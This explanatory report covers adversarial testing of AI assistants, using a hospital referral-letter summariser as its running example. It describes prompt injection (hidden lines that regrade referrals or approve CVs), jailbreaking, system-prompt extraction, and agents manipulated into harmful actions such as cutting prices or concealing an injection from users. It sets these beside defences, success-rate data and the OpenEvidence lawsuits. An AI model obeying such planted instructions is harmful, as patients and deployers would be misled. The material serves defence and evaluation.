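# Adversarial Testing of AI Systems in Healthcare, Law and Critical Infrastructure

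## What adversarial testing is, and how it differs from other checks

Adversarial testing is any testing in which the tester tries to make a system fail. Hospitals, law firms, courts and infrastructure operators now use AI systems built on language models, which are programs trained on text to respond to written input with text. These systems make ordinary mistakes, as all software does. They also have an unusual weakness, which is that an outsider can sometimes change what the model does by adding a few sentences to its input, without breaking into anything. Adversarial testing lets an organisation find out whether this works on its own system before somebody else does.

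### The parts of a deployed system

A hospital's cardiology clinic might use an AI assistant to summarise referral letters from family doctors. The assistant is built on a language model that a company trained for general use. The assistant's developer places a system prompt before every letter. This is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from staff, to summarise the letter in ten lines, list medicines and allergies, and propose a grade of urgent or routine. The model then receives the letter and any attachments, almost all of them written by people outside the hospital. It can also use tools, which are software functions that let it open a patient's record or move a referral into the urgent queue. Engineers call a model that can act through tools an agent. The last part of the system is the cardiologist, who reads the summary and decides how soon to see the patient, sometimes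 without opening the original letter.

The company that builds or supplies the assistant is its provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. The provider's side may include several firms, since a company that sells an assistant often rents the model from another. Those firms know the software but may have no idea how the clinic handles its post. The hospital knows how the post is handled but may not understand the software.

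### Injection, jailbreaking and leakage

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It is direct when the user types the text in, and indirect when the text is in material that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. A referral letter could contain a similar line, invisible on the page, which might make the model grade a routine case as urgent or leave an allergy out of a summary. The weakness is hard to fix because the model receives the system prompt and the letter as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them.

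The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation whose lists of common weaknesses many developers use, published a new top ten for language-model applications in August. Prompt injection ranked first again, although it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried injection yet. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often injection does damage.

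Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training so that it produces something its maker trained it to refuse. Sources disagree about whether this is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classed it as one, but Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to this in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking attacks the model's safety filters.

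The narrower usage is more helpful for the clinic. Someone who adds a line to a letter to move a referral into the urgent queue isn't requesting anything that safety training forbids, because grading referrals is the assistant's job. The hostile letter would still work even if the provider showed that its model refuses every dangerous request in a large test set.

System-prompt leakage is the disclosure of the system prompt, or information in it, to someone not meant to see it. Unlike injection, which gives an outsider some control over the assistant, leakage gives them knowledge. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It attributes the real danger to putting sensitive information such as passwords in the prompt, or relying on the model to enforce who may see what. If the clinic's system prompt contains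 a password for the records system, a leak puts patients' records at risk. If it contains only the rules for grading urgency, a leak helps the next person write a more persuasive letter. The 2026 list includes leakage in a wider category, "hidden context exposure". *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) explains that this also covers retrieved policies, tool descriptions, user roles and permissions.

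### From war games to language models

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs imitate an opponent and decide for themselves how to attack. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

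The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators look for weaknesses in classified systems. Commercial "tiger teams" followed in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, testers began to test locks and deceive staff in addition to probing networks.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red teaming to AI but left open what skills that would take. Microsoft formally set up its AI red team the same year. Interest became widespread only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, and a US executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results. The Trump administration has since rescinded that order. Interest in red teaming grew faster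 than agreement on what the term meant. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, called its meaning "fuzzy", and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) found no coherent theory behind it, only a shared ambition to cover every way a system might do harm.

Programs now do much of the adversarial testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes the attacks, the target answers, and a judge model decides whether each attack succeeded. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a run of 674 attacks and 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model that took about three hours and used no human-written code. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved their stated aim, was roughly 85%.

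A hospital should worry mainly about the judge model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's account of its own testing, found that judge models cope well with hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. A judge can easily spot an insult in a summary, but it needs clinical knowledge to see that a missing blood thinner matters. Judge models have improved a good deal since the paper was written in January 2025, and the systematic review also finds that newer models are far better judges. A hospital can check how reliable the judge is on its own letters by having clinicians mark a sample of the judge's decisions.

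### Red teaming beside other kinds of check

Organisations also check AI systems in other ways, and a supplier may present the result of one check as evidence of something that a different check measures. Penetration testing, the check most similar to red teaming, is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope. A stricter form, threat-led penetration testing, runs on live systems under a regulator's oversight. Benchmark evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. An audit compares an organisation's records and controls with a stated standard. Clinical validation measures whether a medical tool works as intended for the patients it will be used on. Its nearest equivalent in general AI evaluation is field testing, in which researchers watch people use a system over several sessions and record what they go on to do (Schwartz, Chowdhury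 and colleagues, 2025, *Reality Check*).

| Check | What it examines | Question for the referral-letter assistant | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The system as an opponent would approach it, by any permitted route | How could someone make the assistant mislead the clinic or give up records? | Worked examples of failure and their consequences |
| Penetration testing | Named servers, applications and accounts | Can an intruder get into the software or misuse it? | A list of technical flaws, usually repeatable, with a severity for each |
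| Benchmark evaluation | A model's answers to a fixed set of tasks | How accurately does this model summarise, compared with others? | A score that others can reproduce |
| Audit | Records, controls and responsibilities | Does the hospital do what the standard requires? | Findings of conformity or of gaps |
| Clinical validation | The tool on representative patients and in normal use | Are the summaries accurate enough for these patients and clinicians? | Error rates for a stated population and setting |

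The assistant could do well on four of these checks and fail the fifth. Suppose clinicians compare a thousand summaries with the original letters and find very few errors. That is good evidence about how the assistant handles honest letters, but almost none about how it handles a letter written to deceive it, because the sample probably contained no such letters. Similarly, a red team that makes the assistant omit an allergy has shown that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. In Schwartz and colleagues' division, red teaming identifies failures and field testing determines their extent in regular use.

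Attack success rates are percentages, but that alone doesn't make them a link between the two. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats such a rate as a measurement only if the testers have defined what they are estimating and for which attackers. For example, if each hostile letter has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, someone who sends twenty has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). One team might therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same assistant.

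*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026), a proposal for testing company strategy, includes a similar table. Hospital boards could use its warning that a red-team finding does not establish that a system is safe, legal or compliant. The table also limits AI red teaming to the model, its outputs and its misuse, but many specialists would reject that boundary.

### How much AI red teaming should cover

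Majumdar and colleagues think the field has narrowed the idea of red teaming. On their account, it began as an exercise in critical thinking that questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, but AI companies now use it to look for flaws in models they have already built. They want red teams at seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. Testing the model would continue as the smaller, "micro-level" part of the work. The main question would be which of the organisation's own actions or omissions might make the system fail once people rely on it. Lawyers, managers and subject experts would help answer it.

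Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, also object to testing only the model but draw a different conclusion. They treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, which already has agreed rules of engagement, methods for modelling attackers and habits of reporting flaws. Their evidence is a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the planning before an engagement, the scanning, or the exploitation of ordinary software that cyber teams treat as routine. The review shows a gap only in published work. At least one company's own team works differently, and others may too.

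Sinha and colleagues also respond to the view that AI differs so much from software that its testers need separate institutions, and that following the cybersecurity model would hold back a young field. They reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not that part of the system is AI. They add that secure components can combine into an insecure system, and that careful controls can secure a system even when some of its parts are insecure. This argument is persuasive about attackers but less useful where nobody is attacking. Sinha and colleagues concede that cyber red teaming has mostly dealt with harm to organisations, and they recommend bringing in outside experts when an exercise covers harm to people.

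Microsoft's practice fits neither position neatly. By October 2024 its team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, some of them bare models and others complete applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the possible harm and working backwards to the ways it could happen, because the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. In one of their examples, which is close to the clinic's case, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and an assistant that summarises the inbox passes a malicious link to the user. Another operation found a flaw unrelated to AI in a video-processing product, where an outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The remedy was to update the component and isolate it. The team also plays users with no hostile intent, such as a person in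 distress who turns to a chatbot. This is the company's description of its own work, and it includes no figure for what the testers missed.

Testers following the two positions would find different things in the referral-letter assistant. A cyber red team with AI expertise would first agree limits with the hospital, presumably using only invented patients and a copy of the queue. It would then ask who might send a hostile letter, such as a patient tired of waiting or a thief who wants medical records. It would check whether the clinic verifies senders, whether hidden text changes the grade, and whether the assistant's account can open any record or only the one in question. It might discover that the program converting scanned letters into text is years out of date, in which case an attacker would not need to fool the model. The team would demonstrate each finding, and the hospital could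 repeat the test after a repair.

That team could easily miss how the cardiologists use the summaries. If they stopped opening the original letters a few months after the assistant arrived, every wrong summary now goes unchecked, whether an attacker or the model caused the error. Majumdar and colleagues would have a red team raise over-reliance at the design stage and watch for declining performance during maintenance. Their team might also point out that most of the letters are a page long and hardly need a summary. This broader approach is vaguer, though, and much of it resembles what a good clinical safety officer already does. Its findings rest more on judgement than demonstration, and a provider could hold an afternoon's workshop and claim to have red-teamed the product. Majumdar and colleagues admit that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to probabilistic systems, and that the tools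 for their broader version do not yet exist.

Work from 2026 has not settled the debate. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that red teaming still covers a narrow range of risks, mainly those that are easy to measure, suit regulators or have caused public controversy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), on attacks against AI laboratories, calls for teams with both conventional security and AI expertise, much as Sinha and colleagues do.

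For the clinic, the cyber approach is the better place to begin because it produces failures that the hospital can reproduce and fix. However, the test has to run past the altered summary to the cardiologist's decision, because a hidden line in a letter can hurt a patient only if the model follows it and the cardiologist does not notice. A provider that has red-teamed only its model has not tested how the clinic takes in letters or how the person who reads the result responds.

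## Prompt injection: why it cannot be fully repaired

### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that software converts into numbers. The cardiology assistant's system prompt and the referral letter become a single sequence of tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats until the summary is complete. Every earlier token can affect the calculation. No separate component first sorts the sequence into commands to obey and material to work on.

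Developers use markers to show where the system prompt ends and a document begins, and they train the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model follows them only because it has learned to from examples. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how reliably models do this, using probes that read a model's internal state and estimate who the model takes to be speaking. Models judged the source of a passage by how it sounded, so a command on a web page that reads like a user's request is represented inside the model in much the same way as a real one, whatever its label. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning worked on leading models 60% of the time, although baseline attacks almost never worked on them. The degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed even before the model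 began its answer, so the mistake happens while the model is reading.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Security staff often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to a database. Many early websites built those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a surname could read or change the whole database.

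The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot in it and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database parses the command before filling the slot, so the text cannot alter it. If a visitor types a command into a surname field, the database just searches for a customer with that surname.

SQL injection and prompt injection both mix an outsider's text with a developer's commands, but the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. SQL has a strict grammar that defines what counts as a command, and the database can interpret the command without the value. A language model accepts instructions in any wording, and it interprets the letter with the same calculation as the system prompt. As David C puts it, there is only ever "next token". A developer can place the letter in a marked slot, but the model still has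 to read the letter to summarise it, and the injection acts when it does.

Another difference is that the assistant must respond to what a letter means, while a database doesn't need to interpret a surname. If a family doctor writes that a patient needs to be seen within two weeks, the urgency grade should rise. A forged sentence saying the same thing would look identical. Strictly, this is a lie rather than an injection, and it could fool a human reader too, but it shows that even a perfect boundary between commands and content would leave the clinic exposed to some hostile letters.

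David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but David C argues that language models will stay confusable, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for one. This judgement is based on how present models work, and a different design might one day overturn it. Even so, the history of SQL injection is discouraging. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s and its remedy was simple, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases.

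### The layers of defence

Developers try to impose the missing boundary through training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the developer's messages, the user's messages and anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. A referral letter from a tool would therefore rank lowest. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

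Teaching this takes a large supply of attacks, because a model trained on only a few thousand learns to resist those and little else. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its main model in mid-2026. This raised the resistance rate against forged reasoning, the type of attack that Ye and colleagues studied, from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6.

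Training still leaves gaps where an attack differs from the training examples. Against attacks and settings that OpenAI had deliberately held back, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, and Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved". Models are also more vulnerable to attacks that stay close to the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared standard injections, which demand an unrelated action, with injections that ask for a subtly wrong version of the task in hand. On one benchmark, a single attempt at the standard kind succeeded at most 2.2% of the time against six leading models, while the subtle kind succeeded between 3.4% and 16.4% of the time. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 13.7%, but fell back to 2.1% when the altered action was plainly harmful. This suggests that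 models partly rely on noticing that an action looks dangerous, which would not help with a change such as grading a routine referral as urgent.

A second layer screens text before the model acts on it. The simplest filters search for known phrases, and David C warns against them because an attacker can always find another wording. Trained filters work better, but they can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a trained filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a leading Chinese model. The filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but attacks that adapted to it still succeeded 8.2% of the time. It also cut the model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Some filters are more precise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 report on testing the model, describes probes that inspect the results of tools. In coding tests, the probes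 reduced the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded from 13 out of 40 to 4.

Limiting what the model may do works even after an injection has succeeded, because ordinary software outside the model blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the cardiology assistant from opening any patient record while it reads an outside letter. A looser version would let it open only the record of the patient concerned. In some designs, one model plans the steps without seeing the untrusted text, and another reads the text without access to tools. That can stop a letter from triggering a new action, but the model that reads the letter can still return the wrong grade.

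Limits on an agent's actions also have to be tight. In a test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, OpenAI's GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed. Vague requests also increase the risk. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user fully specified the action.

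The last layer of defence is to have a person approve important actions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists a "user confirmation framework" among the protections around its Gemini models, together with filters and the removal of suspicious links. Confirmation works well against an action that the user never wanted and can recognise as odd, such as sending records to an unknown address, but less well against one that looks routine. People who approve fifty correct requests a day may stop reading them. They may also depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. In a large public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), judges checked whether an attack caused a harmful action and whether the visible reply met further conditions, such as hiding the injection from the user. Between a quarter and a half of the attacks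 that caused the action seem to have also met those conditions. Confirmation also doesn't help when an injection makes the model leave an allergy out of a patient summary, because there is no action to approve.

### How often attacks succeed in 2026

The contest provides a baseline for models released in 2025. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out a harmful action in about 16% of chats, compared with only 1–3% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

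The leading developers have since published figures for newer models. Some of Anthropic's come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. Its 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, are designed to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or unwanted payments. Google DeepMind's figures come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which sixteen cooperating agents searched for attacks that would make a model take an action unrelated to its task. OpenAI's figures for its newer GPT-6 Sol come from *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), as cited in the Chinese news report *OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks* (Bao Yilong, 2026).

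| Model | Test | Attacker's allowance | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% | Not given | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 20.0% (public service, which may include safeguards) | Not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios | Anthropic |
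| Claude Opus 5 | Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | None | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | Scenarios from a 2025 contest, attacked by GPT-Red | Repeated queries to the model | Below 4% of attempts | Not given | Wallace and colleagues |
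| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Not given | 2.87% | Not given | Bao |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 scenarios with harmless but unrelated actions | 150 queries, then up to 320 | 13% of scenarios, then 34% | Not given | Kurakin and colleagues |

These rows can't be read as a ranking because some figures count attempts, others count scenarios in which any attempt worked, and each company chose most of its own tests. The comparison with GPT-5.6 is also Anthropic's own assessment of a competitor's model.

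The success rate of attacks on a single test can fall steeply from one model to the next. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that attackers with 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6, while it operated a computer, succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, or 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. The July test also had 14 scenarios and 200 attempts, and attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in one scenario. If the two tests were essentially the same, that is a large improvement in five months. In the browsing test, the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell from 81 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 11 for Claude Opus 5.

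Comparisons with 2025 are harder because the browsing test has changed. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser without safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. On the newer test, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards. The newer test probably contains better attacks, since the model is unlikely to have become four times easier to fool. If so, the published percentages understate how much both models and attackers have improved.

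OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human-written attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, and none worked. On the newer Gray Swan attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20% of the time within 15 attempts. A hospital whose supplier quotes a perfect score should therefore ask how old the attacks used in the test were.

Progress is also uneven between models. In the browsing test without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, against 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same company. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Models that anyone can download did far worse in Kurakin and colleagues' test,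 where GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted attacks in only 1 of 100 scenarios. This matters for hospitals and law firms, which may prefer a downloadable model because it keeps confidential records on their own machines. Older and smaller models are weak too. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested both old and new ones, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

### Designing for the attack that gets through

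David C advises organisations to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the system so that they do little damage. Because the boundary is missing, a developer can show that the hostile texts already tried have failed, but not that every possible one will fail. Attackers can study a defence after its release and look for a new way past it. The deployer has little control over how often they find one, but a good deal of control over what the model can reach when they do. David C measures the danger by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools.

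For the cardiology clinic, this would mean an assistant that can read one patient's record and propose a grade, but cannot send anything outside the hospital. It would take allergies from both the hospital's record and the letter, and mark any disagreement. It could move a referral up the queue automatically, since a mistake would use an appointment that someone else needed sooner, but a member of staff would have to approve any move down. The hospital would also log what the assistant read and did, because attackers usually need several tries, and David C notes that failed requests to tools can reveal an attack early.

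The obvious objection to this argument is that attack success rates are falling. In the browsing test behind The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack got past Anthropic's full safeguards in 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The tests also favor attackers. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the system they are attacking, and that each failure increases their chance of being caught. Someone who mails a hostile letter to the clinic never sees the summary, so they learn little from a failure. Meanwhile, precautions such as checking grades take staff away from patients every day, and a filter as clumsy as PIGuard would make the assistant nearly useless. A single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a hospital's precautions could plausibly harm more patients through delay than they protect from attackers.

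This objection is partly right. Where a mistake is small and easy to reverse, low attack success rates are a good reason to remove confirmations and let the assistant work uninterrupted. The case is much weaker for serious harm. Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of real ones and no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 2%. The scenarios also cover only today's attacks. Kurakin and colleagues first attacked Gemini 4 Argon with three weaker Gemini models, and none succeeded in any scenario within 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon itself did the attacking, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios, which a company testing with only the weaker three would have missed.

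That experiment has limits. The researchers switched off Google's outside defences and chose harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a separate test with those defences on, a similar attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 queries per scenario. So the 34% in the table isn't a forecast for any hospital. But it is good evidence that a low success rate can rise again as better attackers become available, even if the model being attacked doesn't change. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on the model's training alone.

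An average rate also obscures how injections cause harm, because an attack that works once can often be reused, while ordinary errors are scattered. Anthropic observes that a single hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. Wording that reliably altered referral grades could affect every hospital with the same assistant until somebody noticed, even if the supplier's tests had shown a success rate well below 1%. A sensible deployer would therefore use the published rates to decide how much routine work to hand over, and the worst plausible outcome to decide which permissions to withhold. An assistant that proposes grades beside the original letter could be acceptable on both criteria. One that downgrades referrals overnight without human review would need a level of reliability that none of these tests can establish.

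## System-prompt leakage: when disclosed instructions are a legal matter

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the developer wrote in it. Most of the cardiology assistant's prompt would probably be style and know-how, such as the ten-line limit, the order of the headings and a few example summaries. If a rival company reads these, the provider loses some of the advantage it gained by working out which instructions produce good summaries, but no patient is worse off.

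The prompt may also contain safety rules, such as never grading new chest pain as routine or leaving questions about doses to the cardiologist. Leaked safety rules can help someone write a hostile letter, and they can embarrass the provider if they are less thorough than its brochure implied.

A system-prompt leak does the most damage when the prompt contains passwords, database addresses or patients' details. Anyone who obtains a password can use it until the hospital changes it. The hospital cannot make a leaked diagnosis private again, and it may be liable for a breach of confidentiality even if no one misuses the information.

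### Why OWASP says not to rely on secrecy

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP added system-prompt leakage to its list of risks in the 2025 edition. OWASP advises against treating the prompt as a secret or a security control, because a model cannot reliably keep its instructions secret and a security control must not depend on a secret that is likely to get out. A leak therefore matters mainly when the prompt contains something the developer should never have put there.

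The first premise used to be obvious. In March 2025, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said it was "almost impossible" to train a model to enforce its developers' intended limits (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025). His claim now overstates the problem, because the leading models of late 2026 resist most single attempts at injection. But a model can also reveal its rules without reciting them. Someone who submitted a hundred invented letters and compared the assistant's grades could work out much of the grading policy.

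The second premise is the old security engineering rule that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. If ordinary software checks which patient records the assistant may open, an attacker gains nothing by learning about the check. But if the only protection is a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to open other patients' records, an attacker who persuades the model to ignore it can get those records, whether or not they have read the sentence.

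The conclusion holds for passwords, which a developer can store in software that the model never sees. It is less convincing for material that the model needs, such as the grading rules, which have to be in the prompt for the model to apply them. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the wider 2026 category, "hidden context exposure", eighth of ten. That category would include the patient's record, which the assistant has to retrieve to check allergies. Limiting the assistant to one patient's record, already a precaution against injection, also reduces what a leak can expose.

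### Leaked rules as a guide for attackers

One objection is that attackers can use leaked rules to find gaps. This is a serious concern for the clinic. Someone who mails in a hostile letter learns little if it fails, but could learn what to change from a copy of the rules. If the prompt lists fainting during exercise as grounds for an urgent referral, a patient tired of waiting would know to claim that symptom and wouldn't need a prompt injection.

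Secrecy therefore has some value, and OWASP's advice would be too strong if it meant that a hospital should not care who reads the prompt. But secrecy can be lost without anyone noticing, because a former employee of the provider could disclose the text or another hospital with the same product could leak it. The hospital should keep the prompt private but give it to the testers at the start and have them test the assistant as though everyone had read it. A red team that spends its week extracting the prompt will have less time to find out whether a letter can move a referral, which is what the hospital needs to know.

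### The case for publishing the instructions

There is also a case for publishing the instructions of medical and legal tools. A cardiologist who relies on a summary would want to know if the developer had told the assistant to omit medicines the patient stopped taking a year ago. A lawyer would want to know if a research tool had been told to prefer one publisher's cases. These professionals are responsible for the work such rules affect, and they cannot question a rule they have never seen. Publication would also let outside clinicians spot bad rules, and a developer who expects the public to read the prompt is less likely to leave a password in it. Some leading companies already publish their instructions. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a court filing by a medical-AI company, gives Anthropic as an example.

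Unlike a general-purpose chatbot, however, a hospital triage tool affects who is seen first. Publishing its exact threshold for an urgent grade would help dishonest letter-writers more than it would help cardiologists. The prompt also only partly explains what a tool does, since training and retrieved documents matter too, and a reader could easily take a well-written instruction as proof that the model follows it.

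European law favours openness but doesn't settle whether providers must disclose system prompts. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, lists duties under the EU's AI Act to document training and testing and, for high-risk systems, to disclose accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these duties mentions the system prompt by name. The provider could reasonably give the full prompt to the hospital and its testers in confidence, and publish a plain account of the rules that determine what clinicians see, without the exact thresholds.

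### Whether the text is valuable property

Another objection to OWASP's position is that the text is worth money. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, made this argument in court. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) called the system prompt a "crown jewel" that reflected years of investment and experiment and that only a handful of employees could access. Grimmelmann thought the claimed damage was exaggerated and, in the Bloomberg Law article, described the prompt as a "really thin layer of instructions" on top of an existing model. The dispute is hard to judge because the complaint did not include the prompt, even under seal.

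OWASP's advice is compatible with either view, since a text can be commercially valuable and still useless as a security control. But the advice could matter in a trade-secret case. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made. A rival could cite OWASP to argue that developers have long known that prompts get out. The owner could reply that the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law that a court would at some point find that a model-maker had done enough, even if someone clever could still get past its defences.

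### Three lawsuits, no verdict

OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025. It accused two of trying to extract its system prompt and the third of using the chatbot's answers to copy its behaviour.

| Defendant | Court and filing date | Alleged conduct | Claims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | Massachusetts, 26 February 2025 | Dozens of prompts seeking the system prompt, from an account opened with another person's credentials | Trade secrets, computer fraud, contract, copyright circumvention, unfair competition | Withdrawn in October 2025, with the right to sue again |
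| Doximity | Massachusetts, 20 June 2025 | Similar prompts from executives and staff posing as doctors | Initially all of the above, plus others including trespass and defamation | Settled in October 2026 |
| Veracity-Health | Northern California, 26 June 2025 | More than 600 questions, with the answers used to build an imitation | Contract, false advertising, unfair competition | Settlement reported to the court in October 2025 |

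The Pathway papers give the fullest account of the legal arguments. According to OpenEvidence, clinicians got unlimited free use if they registered with a National Provider Identifier, which the US government issues to healthcare providers, while everyone else could ask two questions a week. Pathway's chief medical officer, who lives in Montreal, allegedly registered in September 2024 with the number of a real professional in Florida, then sent dozens of prompts in November. Several disguised a request for the system prompt as a question about a drug. In its complaint, OpenEvidence accepted that rivals may test each other's chatbots, and compared this to a soft-drink maker tasting a competitor's product. But it argued that prompt injection was more like sneaking onto the premises to get the recipe.

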